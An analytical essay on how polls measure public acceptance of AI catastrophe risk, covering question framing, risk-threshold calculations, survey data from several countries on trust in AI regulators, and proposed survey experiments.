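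Opinion could have changed between 2023 and when the 79% figure was collected, and a question about pausing "if AI becomes dangerous" would attract many more people than one about an immediate halt. But nobody can check either possibility without a source, and the figure is too uncertain to use as evidence about China. The best national figure on severe harm comes from Ipsos. In 2023, 48% of its Chinese respondents said a rogue program was likely to cause havoc, up from 36% a year earlier, while 46% said this was unlikely. Ipsos did not include China in the 2023 or 2024 survey on escaped defence systems.

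### Prompts, lists and leading questions

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of research on public opinion, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question. The United States provides a good illustration, because several organisations asked Americans about AI catastrophe in different ways within a few years:

| What Americans answered | Share |
|---|---|
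| Named AI when asked to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 7% |
| Thought a rogue AI program likely to cause havoc in the coming year | 35% |
| Thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| Were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% |
| Considered an AI defence system that escapes human control a real threat | 60% |

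A writer could accurately quote the first row to show that Americans ignore AI catastrophe risk, or the last to show that a majority take it seriously. The 59% comes from the research group Rethink Priorities. It appears in *Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, so the list may favour polls that found alarm.

Part of the difference comes from whether a poll reminds people of AI by listing it as a possible answer. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, then sorted the answers into categories. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. When the polling company YouGov gave people a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them pick up to three, about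 17% picked AI.

The effect may be even larger, because nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while most people in the YouGov poll picked only two causes. The percentage choosing any particular cause should therefore have been lower with YouGov's list, and for climate change it was 38%, compared with 58% in the open survey. AI made up about 8% of all answers in the YouGov poll, compared with about 3% in the open survey. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people do not think of extinction from AI until they see it on a list, and that others think of it but are afraid of sounding silly. The two polls took place a year apart and sampled people differently, so the comparison is not a proper experiment. But the timing probably doesn't explain the gap, since the later poll had the lower figure for AI and interest in AI had hardly faded by 2024.

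Respondents could give only three answers, so someone who thought AI the fourth most likely cause would not have mentioned it. The low unprompted figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 91% consider AI safe. A high prompted figure also doesn't mean that people worry about extinction in daily life.

Earlier questions in a survey can also influence answers, but YouGov found a smaller effect in the United States than critics expected. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Critics objected that an earlier question, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had put people in a fearful mood. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people. It moved the "profound risks" question to the end, let respondents say that extinction from AI was impossible, and asked about eight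 other possible causes of extinction. Again, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

In the second poll, AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and only slightly ahead of an act of God (42%). When YouGov asked about human extinction before naming any cause, only 43% were concerned, although logically nobody should be more concerned about extinction from one cause than about extinction in general. Naming a particular cause seems to make the danger vivid enough that more people say they are concerned.

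YouGov also tested leading wording by randomly splitting the second sample into three groups and asking each, in different words, whether it would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it first mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and 60% when it also gave the critics' case. Each group had only about 330 people, for a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance could explain the differences. The one-sided version had drawn 69% support in the first poll only days earlier, so its results differed more between the two polls than support did between the three wordings. Rethink Priorities later found 51% support with a version that referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000.

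Answers therefore seem to depend more on whether a poll asks about concern, likelihood or priorities, and on whether it uses an open question or a list, than on whether the question is slightly loaded. These experiments took place in two rich countries where most people had heard of AI. A prompt could have a larger effect in Bangladesh or Nigeria, where more people would be learning about the danger from the interviewer, but no poll described here has tested this.

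Asking people for a number avoids some of these problems and is closer to what the claim about refusal requires. According to Elsey and Moss, an earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, but the median was about 15%. PauseAI cites a Public First poll in which people in Britain put the chance of extinction at 9%. The published results of the multi-country surveys give no comparable figure for India, Indonesia or Nigeria.

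### Whether optimists see less danger

Among the people Ipsos surveys reach, disbelief that AI could go badly wrong does not explain why Indonesians and Indians are excited about it. The publics keenest on AI products were at least as likely as others to expect havoc from a rogue program, and in most cases more likely to call an escaped defence system a real threat. In 2024, 77% of Indonesian respondents considered that threat real, and in 2025, 80% were excited about AI products. If the two samples held similar people, at least 57% must have been in both groups, by the calculation used earlier for Indians who were both excited and nervous.

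YouGov's American results show something similar among individuals. Of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the gap is not simply due to frequent users being more anxious in general. Age may explain part of it, since young Americans were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned about extinction from AI, and they probably use it more. People who use AI also do not necessarily like it. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only people unfamiliar with AI fear it will cause extinction.

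Online panels in poorer countries include too many AI users. If users in Indonesia or South Africa resemble American users, these panels exaggerate both the public's enthusiasm for AI and its worry about catastrophe. People who have never heard of AI may feel neither. Most Bangladeshis had never heard of it in 2026, and Ipsos, The Elders, Public First and GlobeScan all left out Bangladesh, Pakistan and Ethiopia.

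## Whether optimism about AI implies acceptance of catastrophe risk

The poll-based reply to the claim that people would refuse AI's catastrophe risk depends on inferring that those who say AI has more benefits than drawbacks would also accept that risk. The publics most enthusiastic about AI see at least as much danger in it as others do, so one cannot reject this inference just by assuming that optimists think AI is safe. Whether it holds depends on how much danger they would accept and for what benefits.

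### The risk threshold

Let *V*₀ be how good a person expects life to be without advanced AI, and *V*₁ how good they expect it to be with advanced AI if all goes well. Give catastrophe a value of zero, and let *p* be its probability. Going ahead with AI is then worth, on average,

(1 − *p*) × *V*₁ + *p* × 0.

The person prefers to go ahead if this is at least *V*₀, which means that

*p* ≤ 1 − *V*₀ / *V*₁.

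The right-hand side is the risk threshold. Suppose Ana and Ben both value life without AI at 100. Ana expects AI to make life slightly better, at 101, so her threshold is 1 − 100/101, or about 1%. Ben expects 110, so his threshold is about 9%. Both would tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, which shows only that their thresholds are above zero.

The difference between Ana's 1% limit and Ben's 9% limit matters because many estimates of the risk fall between the two or above both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures. Ben would go ahead at a 5% risk but Ana would refuse, and both would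 refuse at 16.2%.

One can also turn the formula around and ask how good life with AI would have to be to justify a given risk:

| Chance of catastrophe | Value life with AI must reach (life without AI = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100.1 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 5% (researchers' median) | 105.3 |
| 16.2% (researchers' mean) | 119.3 |
| 20% (the figure in Tristan Harris's anecdote) | 125 |
| 50% | 200 |

The 50% row is realistic for some people. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer fell in a range whose midpoint was 50%. The audience had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

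The values represent how good a person judges their own life to be, which is different from income. Doubling someone's pay might make their life 5% better, or 30% better if they are very poor.

Setting the value of catastrophe at zero is also a choice, and it probably favors accepting AI. It treats the end of humanity as no worse than having nothing oneself. Someone who minds that their children and everyone else would die too might set it at −100. The threshold is then (*V*₁ − *V*₀) / (*V*₁ + 100), which lowers Ben's threshold from 9% to 4.8% and Ana's from 1% to 0.5%. Ben would now refuse AI at the researchers' median estimate of the risk, although his optimism about what AI will do if it goes well hasn't changed.

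### Why optimism might count as acceptance

"Drawbacks" is a broad word, and a respondent who has heard that AI could end in disaster may have counted that possibility among them. Ben would then say yes only if he estimated the risk at below 9%. On this reading, his answer would show that his threshold is higher than the risk he believes in, which is a much stronger conclusion than that it is above zero.

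Indonesia offers the best evidence for this reading. In Ipsos's surveys, large majorities of Indonesians said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks and that an escaped AI defence system was a real threat, so many probably favoured AI on balance while recognising that it could go badly wrong.

Even so, they would have accepted only as much risk as they believed there was. An Indonesian who calls the threat real may think the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. If researchers then convinced her that it was 5%, she could change her answer without being inconsistent, and her earlier optimism in a poll would not have predicted whether she would.

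A second argument is that people with more to gain have good reason to accept more risk. A woman in Dhaka who expects AI to bring her family a competent doctor and her children a decent school may think it would make life 10% better. A well-paid Canadian who already has both may expect a 1% improvement. The woman in Dhaka would then have Ben's threshold and the Canadian would have Ana's, without either misjudging the danger. If the World Bank's hopeful forecast for poor countries is right, thresholds there could reasonably be much higher than 9%. The regional pattern in the polls would then be relevant after all, because publics that are keener on AI would tend to have higher thresholds.

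But a larger gain also gives people a stronger reason to make AI safer before going ahead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best for society, weighing faster growth from AI against a risk of extinction. Even when the long-run risk is almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it. The planner would give up more if AI made growth faster, because there would be more to lose. Similarly, in the simple formula, removing a 5% risk is worth 5.5 points to Ben, who values life with AI at 110, and 10 points to someone who values it at 200. The strongest optimists could therefore be the most willing to accept the risk if the only alternative were no AI, and also willing to give up the most to reduce it.

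### What the pollster left out

The Ipsos statement is about "products and services using artificial intelligence", most of which people can already buy. The catastrophe risk comes mainly from more powerful systems that companies have yet to build. A person can like her translation app and want companies to stop there. She would still have the app if they did, and she may not expect a more powerful model to bring her anything better. If so, her agreement with the statement doesn't show that she would accept any risk of catastrophe. That conclusion follows only for people who had future AI in mind when they answered.

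Most respondents have probably not thought much about catastrophe either, at least in the rich countries where researchers have looked. When pollsters asked Americans and Britons to name likely causes of human extinction, fewer than one in ten mentioned AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When the team also tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move them to action, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

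Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They were looking for messages that would mobilise the public, and a message can also fail because it is badly written. But if they are right, people would avoid thinking about catastrophe for the same reasons when an interviewer asks about benefits and drawbacks. A weak response to warnings would then be poor evidence that people had considered the risk and accepted it.

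The missing alternative, waiting, may matter most. Suppose Ben can have AI now with a 5% risk, or in ten years with a 0.5% risk. Having it now is worth 0.95 × 110, or 104.5. Waiting is better if life with AI would still be worth more than about 105 after the delay, so Ben should wait unless the delay would remove more than about half of the 10 points he hoped to gain. Although he accepts a 5% risk when the alternative is no AI, he may well refuse it when he can wait. Ana, who refuses AI outright at 5%, would accept it after the delay if about half of her much smaller gain remained.

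### Benefit and risk as separate attitudes

Inferring acceptance of catastrophe risk from optimism about AI would be safer if expecting great benefits ruled out fearing great harm. An optimistic answer would then at least imply that the respondent thought the danger was small.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a 1994 article in *Risk Analysis* on the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The more useful a technology seems, the less dangerous people tend to think it is. The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people consult their general feeling about something instead of weighing its advantages and dangers separately. On this account, someone who likes AI would judge its benefits to be high and its risks to be low because they like it.

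If liking AI leads someone to put the chance of catastrophe near zero, their optimism does little to show that they accept a serious risk, because they don't believe they face one. Their optimism would predict their behaviour as long as they kept that belief, but it would not show how much risk they would accept.

More recent research on AI usually measures the two judgements separately. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave people short statements about the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards", and had them rate each one on several scales, including low-risk to high-risk, useful to useless, and positive to negative. Researchers can use these ratings to estimate how much perceived risk and usefulness each contribute to a person's overall opinion. The ratings do not give a threshold for acceptable risk, because "high-risk" could mean one in a thousand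 to one respondent and one in three to another.

The nine-country survey of January 2026 by Jungherr and colleagues had four questions about benefits and four about risks. The benefits included economic growth and help with threats to humanity's existence. The risks included unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, and unchecked AI itself threatening humanity's existence.

They then examined how each set related to support for military uses of AI, also measured on a seven-point scale. With other attitudes held constant, people who scored one point higher on benefits were 0.45 points more supportive. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people who saw more risk would be less supportive. Instead, a one-point increase in perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support. The effect is small, but it goes against the simplest form of the affect heuristic, in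 which people who fear a technology more should support it less.

Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. Some people may see AI as powerful, and therefore as both promising and dangerous. Others may fear AI but still want their own army to have it because they expect rival armies to. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and part of the result could come from respondents who give high ratings to everything.

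A Finn who supports military AI because Russia will build it anyway has not decided that the benefits are worth the danger, and may wish that nobody would build it. People in countries that don't develop frontier AI are in a similar position, since companies elsewhere will build it whatever they say. Some who tell pollsters they are happy to have AI may only mean that they would like to share in the gains from something they can't prevent.

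Jobs are another example of optimism alongside an expected loss. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, the publics most excited about AI were often the most likely to expect it to take their jobs. This was the expectation of 64% of people in Thailand and 58% in India, compared with 14% in the Netherlands. People in some countries call almost any event likely, as their answers about an asteroid showed, so the Indian figure in particular may be too high. But Thais were only 8 points above the average on the asteroid question, which can hardly explain the 50-point gap between them and the Dutch on jobs.

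If Thais welcome AI even though they expect it to take their jobs, their optimism is not naive, and they have apparently accepted a serious personal harm. A defender of the inference could cite this, but accepting job loss does not imply accepting a risk of catastrophe. Workers who lose their jobs can find other, perhaps better, ones, and a government can pay them compensation in the meantime, but people killed in a catastrophe cannot be compensated. The Thai and Indian figures do show that we cannot infer how much harm people expect from how excited they are about AI, so pollsters have to ask about catastrophe directly.

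### Australians and a stated chance of catastrophe

In the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, Noetel and his colleagues at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians about trade-offs. In one, AI would solve climate change and extend lifespans by 20 years, but with a chance of catastrophe. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% chance (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

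Half of this sample had thresholds below 1% for a very large benefit, far lower than self-interest alone would suggest. A 45-year-old woman who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about how many years she has left would have a threshold of 33% (1 − 40/60), because the bargain would give her 60 years instead of 40. To refuse at a 1% risk, she would have to regard the catastrophe as about 50 times as bad as losing her own 40 years.

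She might well refuse, because it could also kill her children, her friends and everyone else. She might also disbelieve the promise, or think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives whatever the odds. The result doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and Noetel's article doesn't define "catastrophic". Respondents who imagined a disaster that killed a million people rather than everyone would have had less reason to refuse.

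About half of the sample did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, though some of these people may have been undecided. This result is awkward for critics of the AI race. Australians are among the publics more wary of AI, and few told Pew they were mainly excited about it. If many of those who did not refuse would accept the risk for a large enough benefit, some of them must not be mainly excited about AI, so acceptance of the risk can also be more common than optimism.

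Four in five respondents also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. At least three in ten must therefore have answered as Ben would, supporting the delay without refusing the 1% bargain. They might accept some risk for a great benefit, but would rather reduce the risk first.

A majority supported even a 50-year delay, presumably for the same reduction in risk. Many of those adults would be dead before the benefits arrived. For them personally, going ahead at a 5% risk would be better than living without AI, unless they expected AI to improve life by less than about 5%. So they either expected little from AI for themselves or were thinking of people who would outlive them.

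Answers to another question look much stricter. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has a risk of death of one in 30 million per flight. A 1% chance of catastrophe is 300,000 times as high, yet at least 44% of the sample must have expected aviation-level safety without refusing the 1% bargain. The two risks are not comparable, because one covers a single flight and the other covers the whole future of AI. People can also expect a high standard but settle for less when offered 20 more years of life. The contrast is a good reason to distrust any poll about acceptable risk that does not mention a benefit. In the same survey, 72% said government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, but that question also did not state what people would have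 to give up.

These results come from a single wealthy country, so they cannot show that Indians or Nigerians would refuse a 1% risk. They also come from an article in which Noetel argues for stronger regulation, and the researchers compiled their technical report in November 2025, before the security incidents of 2026. The results do show that ordinary people can answer the question, and that for many people in one sample, the highest risk they would accept was lower than the estimates AI researchers give.

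Other surveys have covered parts of the same trade-off. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes questions on how likely AI is to lead to human extinction within a decade or two, how much impact extinction would have, and whether to accelerate, maintain, slow or indefinitely pause AI progress. Respondents estimate the probability themselves, and the questions don't state a benefit. The survey that Ipsos ran for Google did present a trade-off, between advancing science and protecting industries, but the worst outcome it included was damage to some industries.

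Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 48% of people in the United States expected more good than harm from AI, while 31% expected more harm than good. The same poll found substantially more support than opposition for measures to curb some kinds of AI. These results don't show whether many optimists wanted limits, because the 52% of the public who were not optimists could have supplied most of the support. Finding out would require comparing each person's answers to the two questions.

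The website *should we build asi* asks visitors to vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), given a 90% chance of utopia, with all diseases cured and everyone richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance that every human being dies. The votes would not represent any public, because people choose to visit, but the question rightly presents the benefit and the risk together, with odds for each. Its main weakness is that it tests only one level of risk, so it cannot distinguish "no" voters who would accept a 9% risk from those who would refuse a risk of one in a million.

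### A question that would measure acceptance

A better question would keep that structure, with a more believable benefit and more than one probability:

> Governments could let companies build AI far more powerful than today's, or they could prevent it and keep the AI we have now. If they allow it, there is a 99 in 100 chance that people in every country, including yours, will live ten more years in good health. There is a 1 in 100 chance that the AI will kill everyone on earth. Should governments allow it or prevent it?

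The pollster would randomly assign each respondent to one of five versions, in which the chance of death is zero, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. Because respondents see only one version, they can't adjust their answers to look consistent. The zero-risk version would identify people who oppose powerful AI for other reasons, such as jobs or religion.

Suppose, using invented figures, 80% say "allow" when there is no risk, 60% at 1 in 1,000 and 35% at 1 in 100. Then 20% object to powerful AI even without a catastrophe. Another 20% have a threshold below 1 in 1,000, 25% between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and 35% at 1 in 100 or higher. A sample of 1,000 would put only 200 people in each group, for a margin of error of about 7 points. A reliable result therefore needs several thousand people per country.

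*Implications for Governance* asks about extinction with a slider that starts at 0% and moves in steps of 1%, so a respondent who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 must choose either 0% or a number ten times too high. Whole numbers are easier to understand than percentages, and an interviewer could show a sheet of 1,000 dots with one in red, which would also help respondents with little schooling. Half the sample should see "allow" first, and the other half "prevent". Neither answer involves agreeing with a statement, so acquiescence bias should affect the results less than it does for Ipsos.

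The pollster could then offer a ten-year delay that cuts the risk to a tenth, to find people who would answer as Ben does. A version in which only Americans and Chinese gain the extra years of life would show how much of the refusal elsewhere is due to the gains being shared unfairly. The pollster should also ask respondents for their own estimate of the danger, because someone who privately rejects the 1 in 100 figure may be answering a different question.

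The pollster should present the usual statement about AI's benefits and drawbacks at the start of the interview, before mentioning catastrophe. The pollster could then count how many of the people who agreed with it would allow powerful AI if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100, in both India and Canada.

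## Whom people trust to decide on the risk

Poll questions about whether governments should allow powerful AI are worded as if governments will decide, but in practice a company in the United States or China may decide for everyone. Someone who would accept the risk can still object to a company making that decision.

### Refusing a risk and refusing its imposition

Ben, whose risk threshold is about 9%, wants powerful AI to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe is 5%. But Carla, who runs an AI company, makes the decision. She expects AI to raise the value of her own life from 100 to 150, so her threshold is about 33%. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, she would go ahead, although Ben would want her to stop. He therefore has reason to want a vote, or a regulator who answers to him, even though he is optimistic about AI and agrees with Carla at 5%.

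He may also object on principle to anyone placing the bet for him. Neither objection depends on pessimism about AI.

Someone can also refuse a risk but accept how the decision was made. Ana, whose threshold is 1%, would refuse a 5% risk. If most voters in her country chose to go ahead in a referendum, she might think they were wrong but accept that they had the right to decide. The number of people who would refuse the risk can therefore be higher or lower than the number who object to how others impose it on them.

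### Trust in four regulators

No international poll has asked who should decide whether to take the risk. Pew comes closest by asking respondents how much they trust the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They can answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "no trust at all" or "not sure".

Poushter and colleagues report that in the 2025 survey, a median of 55% of people across 25 countries had some or a lot of trust in their own country. The medians were 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. More people distrusted the United States and China than trusted them, with median distrust at 48% for the United States and 60% for China.

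Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives the national results, including those for seven large middle-income countries. The last column shows the possible share who trust both the United States and China, worked out in the same way as the overlap between excited and nervous Indians:

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China | Both US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
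| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% | 0–27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% | 18–54% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% | 7–50% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% | 23–61% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% | 0–24% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 58–79% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% | 0–32% |

The share of people who trust both the US and Chinese governments matters because a catastrophe could start in either country. An Indian who trusts only the US government is still exposed to the risks of AI built by Chinese companies. Nigeria is the only one of the seven countries where the poll results imply that a majority trusts both governments. In India, Mexico and Brazil, at most a third do.

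Nigerians and Kenyans trust the United States and China more than they trust their own country. In Nigeria the gap is 33 points. These two results give little support to critics who expect Africans to resent foreign control of AI.

The same is true, less strongly, of middle-income countries. Across the nine in the survey, a median of 50% trust the United States to regulate AI, compared with 35% across the fifteen high-income countries other than the United States. For China, the medians are 39% and 22%. Distrust is greatest in rich countries that don't build AI. In Australia, 67% distrust the United States and 82% distrust China, and in France, 71% and 74% do. So the people most at risk of missing out on AI's gains are not the ones who most distrust the countries that build it.

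In 2026 Pew asked the question in the twelve places new to its survey, most of them middle-income. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) gives the median shares who trusted each to regulate AI as 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The 2025 and 2026 surveys have no country in common on this question, so China's lead over the EU does not show that opinion has shifted. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, while the United States came first only in the Philippines. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI, but no more than about four in ten did in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

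### What the trust question measures

Many of these answers cannot be judgements about AI policy and probably reflect people's confidence in their country as a whole. In 2025 only 46% of Indians had heard or read anything about AI, yet 89% trusted India to regulate it. At least 43% therefore trusted India to regulate AI but did not say they had heard of it. The same calculation gives at least 20% for Indonesia. Pew had given respondents a one-sentence description of AI a few questions earlier, but it did not mention any dangers.

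People are also more likely to trust a foreign country to regulate AI if they like that country. Poushter and colleagues found that 57% of Turks with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Peru, 57% of people who liked China trusted it to do so, compared with 26% of those who did not. A change of president or a trade dispute could therefore change these figures even if nothing changed in AI.

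Naming the government instead of the country makes a large difference in some places. In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their *government* to regulate AI responsibly. In Canada 40% did, while 64% told Pew that they trusted their *country* to regulate it effectively. In Hungary the figures were 33% and 56%. Some Canadians and Hungarians presumably trusted their courts or civil service but not the politicians in office. In Argentina the Ipsos figure was higher, at 61% compared with 33% in Pew's survey. This may be because Pew offered a "not sure" answer, which 23% of Argentines chose, and reached people who are not online. Indonesians gave almost the same answer to both, at 76% and 74%, so high trust there does not seem to depend on the wording or the sample.

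In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their own country to regulate it more than people who were mainly concerned did. The gap was largest in Greece, where 51% of the excited group and 16% of the concerned group trusted their country. People who are excited about AI also tend to trust foreign regulators more. Among Brazilians who were mainly excited, 58% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 48% trusted Brazil.

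People who are optimistic about AI may therefore be less likely to object to having it imposed on them, even though the two attitudes are independent in principle. In Pew's results for 24 countries outside the United States, publics that were less worried about AI tended to trust the United States more. The correlation between the share who were mainly concerned about AI and trust in the United States is −0.58, compared with only −0.14 for trust in China. But many optimists remain distrustful. Even among Brazilians who were mainly excited about AI, about four in ten did not say they trusted the United States.

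Trusting a regulator is also different from consenting to what it permits. A Nigerian who says the US government could regulate AI effectively may be hoping it will do so, and may object if it lets companies take a 5% risk. The word "effectively" makes the question one about competence rather than about who has the right to decide. Pew did not ask about trust in the companies, which make many of the decisions that affect the risk.

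### The gap between rich and poor countries

The second step of the claim about refusal is that the countries that develop AI will take most of the gain from it. A Pew question could show whether people elsewhere believe this. Pew asks whether AI will increase the gap between rich and poor countries, decrease it or not make much difference.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 51% of Americans expected AI to increase the gap between rich and poor countries, 7% expected it to decrease the gap, 16% expected little difference and 25% were not sure. The share who expected a wider gap was higher among graduates (62%) than other Americans (46%), and higher among people who use chatbots (55%) than those who do not (47%).

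Pew put this question to its American panel in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists only the United States, and Pew has published no results from other countries. At least half of the public in a country that develops AI therefore agrees with something close to the second step, but no comparable figure exists for the people who would lose out. Americans also may not object to a wider gap. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

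Pew's 37-country survey asked a different question about inequality, concerning the gap between rich and poor people within the respondent's own country. A median of 28% expected AI to widen that gap and 36% were unsure, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*. In India, 23% expected a wider gap, 12% a narrower one and 21% little difference, while 39% were unsure. Pew Research Center reports that the median share who expected a wider gap was 35% in high-income countries and 22% in middle-income ones.

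These answers cannot replace the missing ones. An engineer in Bangalore, for example, might expect AI to reduce inequality between countries by helping India catch up with the United States, but to increase inequality within India by making rich Indians richer.

### Support for rules and for a pause

If people who are optimistic about AI opposed regulating it, that would be some evidence that they accept the risks of going ahead without regulation. Evidence on whether they oppose it is limited, and poll results depend heavily on whether the question mentions a downside.

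In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI "should have to disclose that use". According to Stanford HAI, 79% did in the average country, while 53% said that AI products excited them. The two groups must overlap by at least 32 points, so at least three-fifths of the people who were excited wanted this rule. Most optimists evidently want some rules for AI. However, a label on a chatbot does not inconvenience respondents or prevent a catastrophe, and people inclined to agree with survey statements will support a proposal that sounds so sensible. The Elders' five-country poll, in which 65% favoured international governance of AI, is similarly hard to interpret, because almost anyone can support governance, however strict or lax they think it should be.

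Support for regulation was much lower when Ipsos mentioned a trade-off. In its survey for Google, only 41% preferred protecting industries through regulation to advancing science, medicine and other fields. In Stanford HAI's chart of 19 countries, the share who preferred advancing science ranged from 46% to 71%, and regulation was ahead in only two. But this question is as slanted as the other, because it sets regulation against medical progress and gives protecting industries as regulation's only benefit. Someone who wants strict safety tests for frontier models but does not care about protecting industries could reasonably choose science.

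In another survey that Stanford HAI describes, Americans could choose between more balanced answers, and 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far. Asking the same question in other countries would show whether Indians and Indonesians want fewer rules than Canadians do, which averages across 20 or 30 countries cannot show.

Each poll on a pause covers a single country, and the wording differs between polls. Students at two elite Chinese universities, most of whom expected AI to do more good than harm, were less supportive of a pause than Americans were. This hints that optimists are less supportive of a pause, though it compares an elite group with a national public.

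Support sometimes persists when a question states what people would give up. In Noetel's survey, four in five Australians backed a ten-year delay that would postpone all the benefits of advanced AI, which is a much harder test of support than a question about labels.

### Leaving the decision to the government

People who place high trust in their own government could be accepting AI's risks by letting it decide for them. A patient who lets a surgeon choose between two operations has accepted the risks of both without knowing what they are. Someone in Jakarta may likewise have no opinion about catastrophe but be content to let the Indonesian government weigh it against economic growth. If so, critics would be wrong to say that nobody had consented on her behalf, at least to risks her government had knowingly accepted.

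Even among Indonesians who were mainly concerned about AI, 69% trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 81% of those who were mainly excited. In Greece, only 16% of those who were mainly concerned trusted their country to do so. In India, 71% of all adults had a lot of trust in their country to regulate AI.

A government can accept a risk for its citizens only if it has considered that risk and has some power over it. Indonesia's government can restrict what companies sell there, but it cannot stop a company in California from training a dangerous model. Governments may also have given the danger little thought. Husan Chahal, an AI risk researcher quoted by Cave in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, says that many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. She adds that they may still be concerned about catastrophic risks but give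 them less prominence in policy. People who trust their government to spread useful technology have not necessarily authorised it to risk their lives.

A trusted government may also decide against taking the risk. Singaporeans trust their government more than most publics trust theirs, and the leaders of Singapore, Kenya and South Africa signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing of frontier models. If people in these countries have left the decision to their leaders, those leaders have so far used that authority to ask for more control over AI companies.

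A survey experiment could distinguish people who would leave the decision to their government from people who would refuse the risk whatever it decided. The pollster would describe the benefits of powerful AI and a 1 in 100 chance that it kills everyone. A random half of respondents would imagine that their government had decided to support developing it, and the other half would imagine that their government had decided to oppose it. All respondents would then say whether they agreed with the decision.

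If 70% agreed in each half of the sample, at least 40% of the public would accept either decision, which means they would be delegating it to their government. If instead 30% agreed with supporting development and 85% with opposing it, at least 55% would back their government only if it opposed development. Those people would be refusing the risk, however much they trusted the government in general.

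To measure how much people object to others imposing the risk on them, a pollster could keep the risk and benefits the same and change only who decides: the respondent's own government, an international body, an American company or a Chinese one. If 60% accepted the decision when their own government made it and 35% when an American company did, the 25-point difference would be due to who made the decision. The experiment would also need a version with no risk of catastrophe, because people may dislike foreign control of AI for other reasons. The Next Web reports, for instance, that in Public First's 15-country poll, people trusted AI models from their own country most, and over three-quarters wanted their data kept in their own country.

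Researchers could test this further by interviewing the same people again after an accident or an election. Edward Lim, who works for a start-up accelerator linked to the National University of Singapore, told Cave that concern was growing in Singapore as news spread of AI agents going rogue. If Singaporeans became more worried but still accepted their government's decisions about AI, that would suggest they had delegated the judgment to it. If those who lost faith in the government also became less willing to accept the risk, their earlier acceptance would have depended on who was in charge.
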